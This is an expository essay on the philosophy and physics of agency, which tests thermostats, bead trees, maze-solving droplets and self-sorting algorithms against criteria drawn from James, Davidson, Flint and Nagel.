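# What distinguishes agents from mechanical systems

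## The question and the terms needed to answer it

An agent is a system that acts towards ends. A person crossing a street is an agent, and most people would agree that a dog chasing a ball is one too. Everything a mechanical system does is a fixed response to present forces or inputs, and an observer can explain it without mentioning any end. A stone rolling downhill is mechanical in this sense. Many other systems are harder to place. Crystals hold their form, pendulums settle after a knock, thermostats keep rooms warm and hurricanes stay together for days, yet few people call any of them agents.

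William James illustrated the contrast in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) by comparing iron filings with Romeo. Filings fly to a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card indefinitely and never go around its edge. Romeo also takes the straightest path open to him to reach Juliet, but if someone builds a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another way. James made the same comparison with air bubbles and a frog. Bubbles that rise through water into an inverted jar stay trapped under its bottom, although a short detour around the rim would free them. A frog in the same place searches about, swims back down and comes out under the rim. James described what Romeo and the frog have in common as "the fixed end, the varying means". An obstacle changes the route they take to their goal, whereas it changes where the filings end up.

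James offered this as a mark of mind, which is narrower than agency, and he reported evidence that casts doubt on it. If an experimenter puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the right foot wipes it off. If the experimenter then amputates that foot, the frog will often wipe with the left foot instead. The physiologist Eduard Pflüger and the critic George Henry Lewes concluded that the frog's movement had a purpose, because a mere trigger mechanism would have kept waving the stump. But James also noted that the movements of a frog with only its spinal cord intact are almost as regular as those of a jumping-jack on a string. He conceded that an outside observer could not tell reflexes from voluntary acts by how well the means suit the end, because they suit it in both. Seeing a system take a detour round an obstacle therefore doesn't establish what kind of system it is.

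### The standard account of action

Philosophers have usually used intention to make the distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency* traces the dominant view to work by Elizabeth Anscombe in 1957 and Donald Davidson in 1963. On this view, an event is an action if it is intentional under some description, or if it results from something that is. Suppose you turn on a light and alert a burglar you had no thought of. Alerting him is still something you did, because it resulted from something you did on purpose.

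Davidson added that an action is a movement that the agent's own mental states both cause and give a reason for. In *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency* (2022), Ferrero gives the example of someone reaching for a glass of water. The person wants to quench a thirst and believes that stretching out an arm will help, and this desire and belief together cause the arm to move. The mental states must also cause the movement in the right way. Davidson imagined a climber who intends to rid himself of the weight of another man on his rope, and who is so unnerved by this intention that his grip loosens. The intention caused the movement, but he did not let go on purpose. Cases like this remain the most persistent difficulty for the theory as an account of human action.

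For anyone trying to classify a bacterium or a thermostat, the trouble starts earlier. The theory requires beliefs, desires and intentions, which most of its defenders take to be internal states that represent something. Davidson thought that having them required language, and so he allowed them only to humans. Harry Frankfurt objected in 1978 that spiders are agents too. A spider that walks across its web is doing something; if a child picks it up and moves its legs, the movement merely happens to it. *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders*, a set of lecture notes, lays out the reasoning in steps:

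1. Some of a spider's movements are its own doing, and others merely happen to it.
2. The very same contrast divides human movements.
3. Spiders neither have intentions nor deliberate.
4. So intention cannot explain the contrast in spiders.
5. So it cannot explain the contrast in humans either.

A defender of the standard view can attack the third step. *Mind and Reality*, another set of lecture notes, raises the possibility that spiders have intentions, citing research on spider cognition by Robert Jackson and Fiona Cross. This reply does not help much, since Frankfurt could repeat the argument with a simpler animal. The second step looks weaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the standard theory may describe intentional agency, one important kind, and leave room for more basic kinds that need no mental representation. That preserves the theory for human beings but leaves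 the basic kinds unexplained. Pacherie (2026) similarly objects in *Agency* that philosophers who begin with intentional human action find it hard to give a positive account of anything more elementary.

### Why the search is for minimal conditions

Definitions from artificial intelligence go to the other extreme. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), quote Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, which defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. A thermostat meets that definition. *A minimalist account of agency in physics* (2023) describes accounts that range from weak to strong. A weak account, which the paper associates with the physicist Carlo Rovelli, counts every system that interacts with another as an agent. A strong one, which it associates with the neuroscientist Giulio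 Tononi, requires some minimal grade of consciousness. The paper seeks an account between the two, as do many people who work on simple organisms.

Barandiaran and colleagues also object that most existing definitions rest on words such as "sensing", "action" and "goal", which are as unclear as "agent", so nobody can use these definitions to decide a disputed case. They start from a description they expect to be uncontroversial, in which an agent is a system that is distinct from its environment and does something by itself, according to some goal or norm. "Norm" means only that the system can succeed or fail, whereas a planet cannot fail to follow the laws of nature.

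These views disagree about bacteria. Biehl (2017), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, notes that many authors count bacteria as agents, sometimes with the qualifier "minimal". The philosopher Fermín Fulda considers them too adaptive to be mere machines, but without the open-ended response to reasons that thinking creatures have. The choice of starting point also affects whether larger systems count as agents. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, compares the intention-based notion with that of the enactivists, who ground agency in the way a system sustains itself, and concludes that only the enactivist notion can establish autonomous agency in groups and in combinations of people and machines.

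According to Ferrero, an agent pursuing a goal keeps going through minor interference, tries to get round obstacles, and stops once it has reached the goal. Physical systems that drift towards an equilibrium can seem to do the same, and Ferrero thinks we might want any minimal conditions for agency to exclude them. He leaves open whether outward behaviour is enough to exclude them or whether we must look inside the system for a representation of the goal. Making progress on that question requires terms that describe what a system does without assuming that it has goals.

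### States, attractors and disturbances

The *state* of a system is everything about it at a given moment that affects what it does next. The state of a playground swing is its angle, speed and direction of motion. The angle alone is not enough, because a swing at its lowest point may be at rest or moving either way.

Baltieri (2023), in *A history of studies of agency*, gives the simplest mathematical form of a system that changes over time. It consists of a set X of possible states and a map α: X → X, which takes each state to the one that follows. Take a cup of coffee in a room at 20 °C, and suppose that each minute it loses a tenth of the difference between its own temperature and the room's. If T is the temperature of the coffee, then

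α(T) = T − 0.1 × (T − 20).

Coffee at 80 °C cools to 74, then 68.6, then about 63.7, and so on towards 20 °C. Iced coffee at 5 °C warms to 6.5 and keeps rising towards 20 °C.

An *attractor* is a state, or a set of states, towards which a system moves from many starting points. For the coffee it is 20 °C. An attractor can also be a repeating cycle. If someone briefly slows the pendulum of a clock, it returns to its usual swing, and the attractor is the whole cycle of that swing. The *basin of attraction* of an attractor A is the set of all starting points from which the system ends up in A. In symbols, a state x belongs to the basin if the sequence x, α(x), α(α(x)), … approaches A. A rocker light switch has two attractors, on and off. If someone presses it a little and lets go, it springs back, but if they press it past the middle, which is the border between the two basins, it snaps to the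 other side.

The *end state* of a system is the state it tends to reach or keep, whether or not the system has a goal. For example, the end state of the coffee is 20 °C.

A *disturbance* is an outside influence that pushes a system away from its end state, like the finger on the switch. If the system is still inside the same basin afterwards, it returns to that end state. A disturbance changes the system's state but not the map α, whereas a change of environment can change α itself. If someone carries the coffee outside on a freezing day, the 20 in the formula becomes a 0, and the coffee moves towards a different end state. Recovering from a disturbance is therefore different from coping with a changed environment, and evidence that a system can do one is not evidence that it can do the other.

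### Regulation and policy

In *regulation by error*, which engineers call feedback, a system corrects a deviation that has already occurred. For example, a person in the shower feels the water turn too hot and reaches for the tap. In *regulation in advance*, or feedforward, a system responds to a sign of a disturbance before the disturbance has had its effect. In a house where flushing the toilet draws cold water away from the shower, a person who hears the flush avoids being scalded by turning down the hot tap at once.

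The second bather's response is a case of *anticipation*, a present change of state that depends on what is likely to happen later. The bather may respond this way because they have a *model* of the plumbing, an internal structure whose states correspond to states of the environment and which the bather can use to predict them. But a habit of reaching for the tap at that sound would produce the same movement, so anticipation alone does not establish that there is a model. In living things, the regulated quantity is often an *essential variable*, one that must stay within limits for the system to survive, such as body temperature.

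A *policy* is the rule by which a system's situation or inputs determine what it does. A driver who stops at red and goes at green is following one. A policy need not involve deliberation, so a thermostat that switches the heating on below 19 °C and off above 21 °C has one too. According to *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025), Russell and Norvig put "simple reflex agents" at the bottom of their scale. These agents respond only to what they perceive at the moment, using fixed rules that pair a condition with an action. Systems on the next step up add a simple internal model to such rules.

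A fixed policy can be long and full of exceptions. In James's example, if Romeo's policy already includes "where there is a wall, climb it", he gets over the wall without changing his policy. To find out whether he can change it, one would have to put him somewhere his present policy fails.

### Three meanings of "adaptation"

Biologists, physiologists and engineers use "adaptation" for different processes, and arguments about agency easily slide from one to another.

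In evolutionary adaptation, a population changes over generations because some variants leave more offspring. Arctic foxes have thick fur for this reason, not because individual foxes altered their coats in response to the cold. In sensory adaptation, a receptor or nervous system adjusts its sensitivity to a steady stimulus, as when a visitor stops noticing the smell of a house after a few minutes. This change happens within one individual, but it can be part of a fixed policy whose response depends on both recent and present inputs.

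In the sense most relevant to agency, adaptation is a change of policy that restores success after the environment has changed. A pedestrian who moves from Paris to London has to learn to look right before crossing. Looking left first worked in Paris but is dangerous in London, and the new habit makes crossing safe again. In this report, "adaptation" without a qualifier has this meaning. Kenton and colleagues use adaptation to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if it knew that its choices had different effects, and *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts their definition.

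### The cases, the system and the order of the tests

Baltieri's candidates for agency run from a rolling ball and a hurricane to chatbots and an octopus. Five simple cases are enough to show where the tests differ:

- A ball in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a push.
- A crystal grows as particles from a liquid lock into a regular pattern. It is an example of self-assembly, the formation of an ordered structure by parts that interact without outside direction.
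- Coupled pendulums hang from a shared beam, so that each one shakes the other, and they can settle into a common rhythm.
- A thermostat switches heating on and off to keep a room near a set temperature.
- A bacterium swims towards higher concentrations of food.

Before testing any of these, the tester has to decide where the system ends and its environment begins. For the thermostat, the system could be the box on the wall, the box and the boiler, or both of them and the room. The room's temperature is part of the system's state if the room is included, and an input if it isn't. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that an observer can draw such boundaries almost at will, and can call a table, a pen, a computer and a lamp one "workplace" system because it is convenient. The first boundary is therefore provisional. It has to be definite enough for a test to have a result, and the tester should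 be ready to redraw it if the result depends on where it was drawn.

The tests then come in this order, roughly from the easiest to pass to the hardest:

1. Does the system return to an end state after a disturbance?
2. Does it act before a disturbance takes effect?
3. Does it find a new way of acting in a new environment?
4. Are the boundary and the goal its own, or did an observer or designer supply them?

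The first three concern what a system does, and an experimenter can apply them to any system with an agreed boundary. The fourth makes that boundary open to dispute. Some theorists go further and argue, as *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) does, that whether a system has agency always depends on the frame used to describe it.

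## First test: does it return to an end state after a disturbance?

To run the first test, an experimenter pushes a settled system away from its end state, lets go, and watches whether it comes back. A single push proves little, because a system may recover from a small knock and not from a large one. A fuller version has four steps:

1. Draw the boundary of the system, list the quantities that make up its state, and decide how long to wait for a return.
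2. Leave the system alone until it settles, and record the state it settles in.
3. Push one quantity by a known amount, stop pushing, and record where the system ends up.
4. Repeat with larger pushes, with other quantities and from other starting points, until the system no longer comes back.

The results roughly map the basin of attraction. The plan has to specify the waiting time because no physical system keeps its end state forever. A thermostat holds a room at 20 °C for years, but not once its parts corrode.

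### The simplest case

The simplest system that passes has one quantity x, an end state x*, and a speed of return proportional to the distance still to go:

dx/dt = −k(x − x*)

Here dx/dt is the rate at which x changes and k is a positive constant. Because of the minus sign, x falls when it is above x* and rises when it is below. The cooling coffee followed the same rule in steps of one minute. The solution is

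x(t) − x* = (x(0) − x*) e^(−kt),

so the displacement shrinks by the same fraction in every second. Suppose that k is 0.5 per second and a push displaces x by 10. After two seconds about 3.7 of the displacement remains, after four seconds about 1.35, and after ten seconds about 0.07. If a second push adds 5 at the four-second mark, the displacement jumps to 6.35, and about 0.32 remains at ten seconds. The second push delays the return but doesn't change where x is heading.

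A system fails the test if k is zero or negative. If k is zero, x stays where the push left it, like a book slid along a table. If k is negative, x moves farther from x*, like a pencil tipping over after being balanced on its point.

In this example every starting point leads to x*, so varying the starting point reveals nothing new. Varying it is informative in a system that follows dx/dt = x − x³, which has end states at 1 and −1 and a border between their basins at 0. Like the light switch, a system resting at 1 returns there if pushed to 0.5 but moves to −1 if pushed to −0.5. An experimenter who tried only small pushes would not find the other end state.

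### Resisting, springing back and reorganising

People often call a system that passes this test resilient, but they use the same word for other abilities. *Resilience and active inference* (Miller, Albarracin and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three meanings in a review of the literature. Diamond and concrete are resilient because they resist change. A rubber band is resilient because it springs back when stretched. A person may be resilient by reorganising, which means widening the range of states and courses of action in which they can do well when their surroundings change.

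These abilities correspond to different parts of the mathematics. Resistance affects how far a given push moves x. Springing back depends on k and on the extent of the basin. Reorganising replaces the equation with another one. The first test measures only springing back. If a tester hits a concrete block and it does not move, the test does not apply, because, as Miller and colleagues point out, an object that never moved cannot bounce back. Reorganising is closer to adaptation, which the third test covers. The distinction is easy to lose because Miller and colleagues call reorganising "plasticity", a word that philosophers of biology use for something much more modest.

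### Flint's optimizing systems

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Alex Flint defined an optimizing system as a physical system that tends to move into a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger basin of attraction, despite disturbances along the way. Flint includes everything relevant in the system, so that nothing outside it does the optimizing. When a team builds a house, for example, the system consists of the builders, their food, the bricks, the blueprint and the site. If someone knocks down a wall overnight, the builders put it back the next day.

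One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts an estimate to reduce an error. The error here is (x² − 2)², which is zero when x is the square root of 2. Its slope is 4x(x² − 2), and at each step the program subtracts a small multiple of the slope from x. With a multiple of 0.05 and a first estimate of 1, the estimates are 1, 1.2, 1.33, 1.39, 1.41. If someone changes the estimate to 2 while the program is running, the next step brings it to 1.2 and the sequence continues as before. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change.

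Not every starting number leads to the positive square root, although Flint suggests that any will do. The error is also zero at the negative square root, so if someone overwrites the estimate with −1, the program goes to −1.41. Changing the starting point reveals this second end state, as it did with the two end states above.

A ball in a valley is an optimizing system too, and so is a tree, which keeps growing towards its full size after someone cuts off a branch. Many trees sprout again even from the stump. Billiard balls in motion are not an optimizing system, because moving one changes where they all come to rest. Flint also excludes a bottle of water with its cap on, because its basin is no larger than its target. The water stays inside, but if someone took a molecule out, nothing would bring it back.

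A result holds only for a stated boundary, end state and waiting time, so much depends on the first step of the procedure. Flint excludes a satellite in orbit because a nudge puts it into a new orbit and it does not return to the old one. But thin air slows a satellite in low orbit until it falls, and most nudges don't prevent this. If the tester waits that long and takes wreckage on the ground as the end state, the satellite passes. Many satellites also carry thrusters that correct their course. If the boundary includes the thrusters and their controls, the satellite passes because it returns to its old orbit.

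Flint does not treat all the systems that pass as equal. He compares them in three ways:

- *Robustness* is the number of ways in which one can disturb a system, and how strongly, before it stops heading for its target. A ball in a valley recovers from a change of position or speed, but if someone puts a barrier across the slope, the ball stops there. A robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over.
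- *Duality* is the degree to which one can separate the part that does the optimizing from the part it acts on. The robot and the ball are easy to separate. In a tree there is no such division.
- *Retargetability* is the possibility of giving the system a new target by a tiny physical change. A few altered memory cells could make the robot carry the ball to the top of the valley, whereas no tiny change would make the ball roll there by itself.

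The robot also makes the system more fragile in one respect, since cutting a single wire could disable it. A single score therefore can't capture robustness, because one system may recover much better than another from one kind of disturbance and much worse from a different kind.

The barrier in the valley plays the same role as James's card over the magnet, since it stops the ball but not the robot. When the slope is clear, both systems return the ball to the bottom, so both would pass a test that only displaced the ball. A tester would see the difference only after changing the conditions under which the ball has to return.

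### Measuring how small the target is

Flint's definition requires the target to be small compared with the basin. If both contain a finite number of states, one can measure the narrowing in bits:

narrowing = log₂(number of states in the basin ÷ number of states in the target)

Each bit stands for one halving of the possibilities. If a system can start in any of 1,000 states and always ends in one of 4, the ratio is 250 and the narrowing is log₂ 250, or about 8 bits. For the bottle with its cap on, the basin and the target are the same size, so the ratio is 1 and the narrowing is zero.

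This measure is useful for comparing systems with the same list of possible states. It doesn't depend on how a system reaches its target. A ball that rolls from any of 1,000 starting points to one of 4 resting places scores 8 bits, and so does a robot that carries the ball there.

### Three objections to the definition

Critics have objected that the clause about disturbances adds nothing, because a system by definition returns from anywhere inside the basin, and Flint does not expect it to return from outside. The objection is correct on Flint's own terms, because he describes a closed system whose state covers every piece of matter in it, so even a new barrier counts as a change of state.

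The clause adds more if the tester treats the surroundings as outside the system. A barrier then counts as a change of environment, and a ball that recovers from every push may still not get past it. The timing of disturbances also matters. In the worked example, a push of 10 every second would eventually hold x more than 15 away from x*, even though x would move back towards x* after every push. Flint's robustness profile records such limits, which are left out if we say only that a system has an attractor.

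A more damaging objection is that "small" depends on how one counts states. Suppose a program only sets a number to zero. If the computer stores the number in 8 bits, the program narrows 256 possible starting values to one, which is a narrowing of 8 bits. If the computer uses 64 bits, the narrowing is 64 bits. The 64-bit program would then be eight times as strong an optimizer as the 8-bit one, although both do the same trivial thing.

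The count can also change with the level of description. Suppose ten gas molecules wander freely between the two halves of a box, and the target is a nearly even split, with four, five or six molecules on the left. If a state is the number of molecules on the left, from 0 to 10, the target contains 3 of 11 states and the narrowing is about 1.9 bits. If a state specifies which half each molecule is in, the target contains 672 of 1,024 states and the narrowing is about 0.6 bits. A real box of air has so many molecules that almost every arrangement is close to even, so the more detailed description gives almost no narrowing.

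Flint uses the detailed count to deny that the universe as a whole is an optimizing system. The universe is moving towards disorder, but disordered arrangements make up nearly all possible arrangements, so the target is not small. The same reasoning could undermine his other examples. When a ball settles in a closed valley, friction turns its motion into heat, and that heat can spread over the valley's atoms in vastly more ways than there were positions for the ball. The ball's target is small only if the tester chooses, sensibly, to count the ball's positions and ignore the atoms. The best safeguard is to fix the list of states before the test and compare only systems that share that list.

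The last objection is that every attractor with a large enough basin qualifies, however dull. A metal bar heated at one end returns to an even temperature. A large black hole draws in nearby matter from many starting positions. Flint accepts that such cases are optimizing systems, and he has conceded that, for this reason, his definition is not yet a good definition of agency. *Defining optimization*, by a research group in agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents are), also accepts that attractors are optimizers, but calls them boring ones and reserves the word "agent" for a more interesting class within them. This position is consistent, but it doesn't explain how to separate agents from other attractors. That problem is harder for self-assembling droplets and particles that draw on outside energy, since their recoveries look far more lifelike than a ball's.

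### The older criteria of Sommerhoff and Nagel

Philosophers had met this difficulty decades earlier. In the 1940s Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), tried to explain goal-directed behaviour in physical terms, as did many others after him. They kept running into what Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls the equilibrium problem. If goal-directed behaviour is defined as a tendency to keep or regain some state, the definition fits a pendulum coming to rest as well as a woodpecker hunting for grubs.

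Ernest Nagel (1977), in *Goal-Directed Processes in Biology*, tried to solve the problem with three conditions. A process is *persistent* if the system adjusts, within limits, to changes that threaten to keep it from the end state. It is *plastic* if the system can reach the end state by different paths or from different starting points. The procedure above already tests persistence by displacing the system and plasticity by varying the starting point. A marble in a bowl satisfies both conditions, as Nagel knew. His third condition, taken from Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950), requires the variables controlling the process to be *independent*, meaning that, within certain limits, any value of one is compatible with any value of the others at the same moment.

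Nagel's main example was the water content of the blood, which mammals keep at about 90 per cent. When it rises, the kidneys remove more water; when it falls, the muscles release more. Suppes (1980) explains in his *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited* that Nagel wanted criteria an observer could apply to behaviour without inspecting any internal program that controls it. The independence condition was therefore attractive, since it uses no biological terms and can apply to a machine as easily as to a kidney.

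The important variables in the first test are the disturbance and the correction. When a ball is displaced in a smooth round bowl, its distance from the bottom determines how steep the bowl is at that point, and the steepness determines the force pulling the ball back. For small displacements the force is close to −cx, where x is the displacement and c is a constant that depends on the bowl and the ball's weight. Each displacement therefore allows only one force, which at x = 2 is about −2c. The ball fails Nagel's condition because the correcting force is not independent of the displacement.

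In a house with a thermostat, the room's temperature is the disturbed quantity and the heater's output is the correction. No law of nature makes the two correspond. If someone cuts the wire between the thermostat and the boiler, the room can be at 12 °C with the heater off or at 28 °C with the heater on. The temperature and the output correspond only because the thermostat links them, so the thermostat passes the test as a case of regulation by error.

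### Does the independence condition work?

Bedau argues that no version of the condition separates systems with goals from those without. If the condition requires only that two independent variables affect the system, then a pendulum on a rubber band whose length changes with the air temperature satisfies it. Gravity and temperature are independent, but nobody would say the rubber band gives the pendulum a goal. If the condition requires two independent restoring forces, then a steel bob hung above a magnet satisfies it, because gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back to the centre.

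The version that excludes the ball also excludes a working thermostat. It requires the correction to be independent of the disturbance, but a thermostat works by running the heater longer the colder the room gets. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield made a similar criticism, and Nagel replied by disregarding any match between disturbance and correction that the system itself produces. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that spread as a steam engine speeds up and so reduce its supply of steam. If someone unhitches the governor from the engine, the arms can have any spread at any engine speed. The cut wire in the thermostat example applies Nagel's revised condition.

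According to Bedau, the marble still passes the repaired test, because its return also depends on the structure of the system. If someone smashes the bowl, the marble no longer rolls back. This reply is weakened by a difference between the two cases. When the governor is loose, the arms and the engine still work and can take any combination of values, whereas a marble on the fragments of a bowl has lost its restoring force. But Bedau could use a soft rubber bowl instead. Someone could bend it to combine almost any displacement with almost any force, and then the marble would seem to pass.

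The criterion still identifies only one real difference in how the two systems are built. A thermostat contains a link that one can cut while leaving the sensor and the heater in working order, and the marble and the bowl have no such part. Even this difference depends on how the tester divides each system into parts. The criterion also separates less than Nagel hoped. It groups the thermostat with the kidneys and the woodpecker, and many people who would grant the thermostat a goal in some thin sense would still not call it an agent.

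### What a pass shows

A system that passes the first test has an attractor. The tester also learns something about the size of its basin and the speed of return, which helps predict how the system will respond to a disturbance. The test rules out satellites without thrusters, billiard balls and books on tables. If the system also has a link that the tester can cut, it regulates by error. But a mechanical system can do all of this, and the equation for the simplest case contains only the present value of x and two constants.

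A long, indirect chain of causes gives a pendulum no more of a goal than it has on a plain string. Bedau imagines a pendulum that hangs from a balloon on a rubber band, above an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall. A device adjusts the band's temperature according to the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge.

Passing the test also doesn't show that the system could get anything wrong. A thermostat set to 20 °C might, because of a fault, keep the room at 30 °C. If a tester opens a window, the room cools and then returns to 30 °C, so the thermostat passes with 30 °C as its end state. If that end state were its goal, the thermostat would be working perfectly, despite the fault. Bedau makes this point about defective systems in general. We therefore can't tell from where a system ends up whether it has the norm that Barandiaran and colleagues require of an agent.

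Bedau thinks a goal-directed system must do some good for someone or something. He imagines an animal whose organ of balance works like a marble in a bowl. The animal stays upright as long as the marble stays at the bottom, so the marble's return serves a purpose. The first test can't distinguish this marble from one in an ordinary bowl, because both roll back in the same way. Whether benefit is the right criterion is discussed under the fourth test, which concerns whose goal it is.

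## What self-assembling matter can do without being an agent

Some lifeless matter seems able to reach an end state by a roundabout path, which James's iron filings could not do. Metal beads in oil can join into a branching structure that re-forms after someone breaks it, and oil droplets can take the shortest way through a maze. Whether this counts towards agency depends on where the path came from. A system might find a detour itself, by trying routes or using something it has learned. Or its surroundings might already contain a gradient, a steady change in some quantity from place to place, that leads round the obstacle, so the system only has to follow it.

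### Order at rest and order that needs a flow of energy

At constant temperature and pressure, matter moves towards the state with the lowest free energy, G = H − TS, where H is its heat content, T its temperature and S its entropy, roughly a measure of disorder. That state can be an ordered one, such as a crystal. When salt crystallises out of a cooling solution, the particles lose entropy but release enough heat to lower G overall. Kondepudi, De Bari and Dixon (2020) note in *Dissipative Structures, Organisms and Evolution* that thermodynamics predicts this end state but not the path to it. The protein shells of many simple viruses form in a similar way, and biochemists can make complete shells by mixing the purified proteins in a test tube. Once formed, neither a crystal nor a shell needs energy to keep its form.

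Heating a thin layer of liquid strongly enough from below makes it organise itself into convection rolls, in which warm liquid rises and cool liquid sinks. The rolls disappear soon after the heating stops. Physicists call such patterns *dissipative structures* because they last only while energy flows through them and spreads out as heat. A hurricane is another example, since it draws its energy from warm seawater and weakens when it moves over land.

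Both kinds of order can repair themselves. A crystal with a chipped corner regrows it in a saturated solution, though not on a dry shelf, because a particle that lands in the gap touches more neighbours and binds more tightly than one on a flat face. If someone breaks up a convection roll by stirring it, the heating creates it again, and a hurricane whose inner ring of cloud breaks down can form a new one from storms farther out. According to Kondepudi and colleagues, dissipative structures heal because the processes that built them are still at work inside them. The crystal also repairs itself by the process that formed it, which is growth. Nothing has to detect the damage in either case, so the repair is no better evidence of agency than the original formation.

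### Beads that move towards more current

The most lifelike of these structures may be the one that Kondepudi, Kay and Dixon (2015) describe in *End-directed evolution and the emergence of energy-seeking behavior in a complex system*. They put 10 to 60 chromium beads, each 4 mm across, into a 15 cm dish with 60 ml of thick oil. A metal ring in the oil was the electrical ground, and an electrode hung about 4 cm above the surface. When they applied 15,000 to 30,000 volts, the beads left the centre of the dish and lined up in strings. Once a string touched the ring, the current jumped and the beads formed a tree with swaying branches. At about 26,000 volts, the trees had a different shape in every trial, but the current always rose to practically the same level.

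The experimenters described this end state by the rate at which the system produces entropy:

Σ = V × I ÷ T

Here V is the voltage, I the current and T the temperature. At 26,000 volts and 50 microamps, for example, the system turns 1.3 watts into heat, which at 295 kelvin gives a Σ of about 0.0044 watts per kelvin. Since voltage and temperature hardly changed during a trial, Σ rose and fell with the current. In this dish, "moving towards higher entropy production" therefore means moving to where more current flows.

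Several experiments suggested that the trees do this. In one, two plastic gates held the foot of an unbranched tree in a stretch of the ring where it drew little current. When the experimenters opened a gate, the tree moved to a place where it drew more. In another, they tilted the dish by 5 degrees for 5 seconds, which shifted the tree to a place where it drew less current, and it moved back once the dish was level. When they coated part of the ring with a material that resists current, a tree that reached the edge of the coating backed away. When they broke off a branch, the loose beads reattached, sometimes in a new arrangement, and the current recovered.

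There is no general theory of which systems will behave like this. A resistor at constant voltage does the opposite: as it heats up, its resistance rises and it draws less current. But physicists understand some of the forces in the dish. According to *Functional Interdependence in Coupled Dissipative Structures*, charge from the electrode builds up on the oil and on the beads, which become unevenly charged and are therefore attracted to the ring. A tree swings because charge collects on the oil around it and then drains away through the beads. De Bari, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Oscillatory dynamics of an electrically driven dissipative structure*, reproduced the swinging with a model of the electromagnetic forces alone. All this is consistent with the trees responding to local electrical conditions.

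None of the experiments required a detour. The gate was an obstacle, but the experimenters removed it. A test like James's comparison would put a rich stretch of the ring beyond a poor one, so that the tree had to accept less current for a while to get more. The coated ring experiment suggests that the tree would turn back, as it did there as soon as it met worse conditions.

In another experiment, Kondepudi and colleagues arranged 20 beads as several small trees, although a single tree of 20 would have drawn more current. After repeated tilts of 5 degrees for 10 seconds, the beads tended to regroup into longer trees, with pairs joining into fours. The researchers conclude that the system can leave some states for better ones "given the necessary perturbation". An experimenter also had to supply that perturbation here, by tilting the beads.

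### Droplets that follow acid through a maze

In *Maze Solving by Chemotactic Droplets* (2010), Lagzi, Soh and colleagues reported a system that does take detours. Adamatzky (2016) gives the details in *Physical maze solvers. All twelve prototypes implement 1961 Lee algorithm*. The maze was about 16 mm square, with channels 1.4 mm wide, and held an alkaline solution. The experimenters placed a gel block soaked in hydrochloric acid at the exit and waited about 40 seconds while acid spread through the channels. Then they put a one-microlitre drop of oil, mixed with a weak acid, at the entrance. The weak acid leaked from the drop and changed the liquid's surface tension by an amount that depended on how acidic the liquid was. Surface tension therefore differed between the drop's two sides, and the resulting flow carried it towards the exit along the shortest path.

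Adamatzky compares this with a route-finding method that Lee published in 1961. A program labels the exit 0, the squares next to it 1, the squares next to those 2, and so on until every open square has a number. Anyone in the maze can then reach the exit without any further search, by always stepping to a lower number. In the droplet's maze, the spreading acid does the labelling, and the droplet only follows local differences in acidity.

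The droplet may move farther from the exit, measured in a straight line, but it never moves toward weaker acid. It gets around the maze walls because acid cannot pass through them and reaches it only by the open channels, so the gradient the droplet follows already bends round every corner. The iron filings fail because a magnetic field passes through the card and pulls them straight at it. If someone replaced a maze wall with a membrane that let acid through but held back oil, the droplet would probably press against it just as the filings press against the card.

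Systems that nobody would call agents solve mazes in the same way. If the channels contain helium and an experimenter applies a high voltage between the entrance and exit, the gas glows along the shortest path within half a second. Dyed liquid under pressure takes about half a minute. In *Maze solvers demystified and some other thoughts* (2017), Adamatzky describes the shared principle as "mapping and tracing". In *Maze-solving by chemotaxis* (2010), Reynolds predicts that anything following a chemical gradient will find the shortest route through a maze of any shape, and notes that parasitic worms do so in soil on their way to plant roots. Finding the shortest route is therefore weak evidence of agency, even when the maze solver is alive.

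Adamatzky describes two other cases that fall between finding a route and being given one. One is Theseus, a mechanical mouse built by the mathematician Claude Shannon. Nothing in its maze marked the way. A mechanism under the floor moved the mouse in a random direction and, if its copper whiskers touched a wall, pulled it back and chose another direction. If the mechanism counts as part of the system, Theseus found its own way around obstacles. But Shannon had designed the search rule, and the rule did not change when the mouse hit a wall.

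The other case is a living epithelial cell, the kind that lines organs and skin, in a maze with channels about a hundredth of a millimetre wide. These cells crawl towards higher concentrations of a growth factor, which was initially spread evenly through the maze. The cell absorbed the growth factor around it, depleting the dead ends, while more came in through the exit. This produced a gradient that led the cell out. The cell helped to make this gradient, but the gradient also depended on the large supply that the experimenters left outside.

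### Numbers that sort themselves

A computer simulation makes a stronger claim, because its moving parts have no gradient to follow. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, took three standard methods for putting a row of numbers in order and removed the central program that normally moves the numbers. Each number, which they call a cell, moves itself by a fixed rule:

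- Under the *bubble* rule, a cell swaps with its left neighbour if that neighbour is larger, or with its right neighbour if that one is smaller.
- Under the *insertion* rule, a cell swaps only with a larger left neighbour, and only once all the cells to its left are in order.
- Under the *selection* rule, a cell has a target position, at first the far left. It swaps with the cell there if that cell is larger. Otherwise its target shifts one place to the right.

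The researchers then made some cells defective. These never started a swap, and some could not take part in one at all. To look for detours, the team measured *sortedness*, the percentage of cells that are larger than the cell to their left (the first cell always counts). Sometimes sortedness fell before it rose again. The researchers call this *delayed gratification*, meaning a move away from a goal that makes later gains possible, and they score it as

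D = (rise − fall) ÷ fall.

Under the bubble rule, the average score was 0.24 with no defective cells, 0.29 with one, 0.32 with two and 0.37 with three. Under the insertion rule, it rose from 1.1 to 1.19. It showed no clear trend under the selection rule. Zhang and colleagues infer that cells following the first two rules backtrack more when there are more defective cells, and that this is a response to the defective cells rather than random wandering. They find it especially significant that the rules contain no randomness and no step that checks whether a move has helped. They see the beginnings of minimal agency in the results, though they add that everything the cells do follows from the rules.

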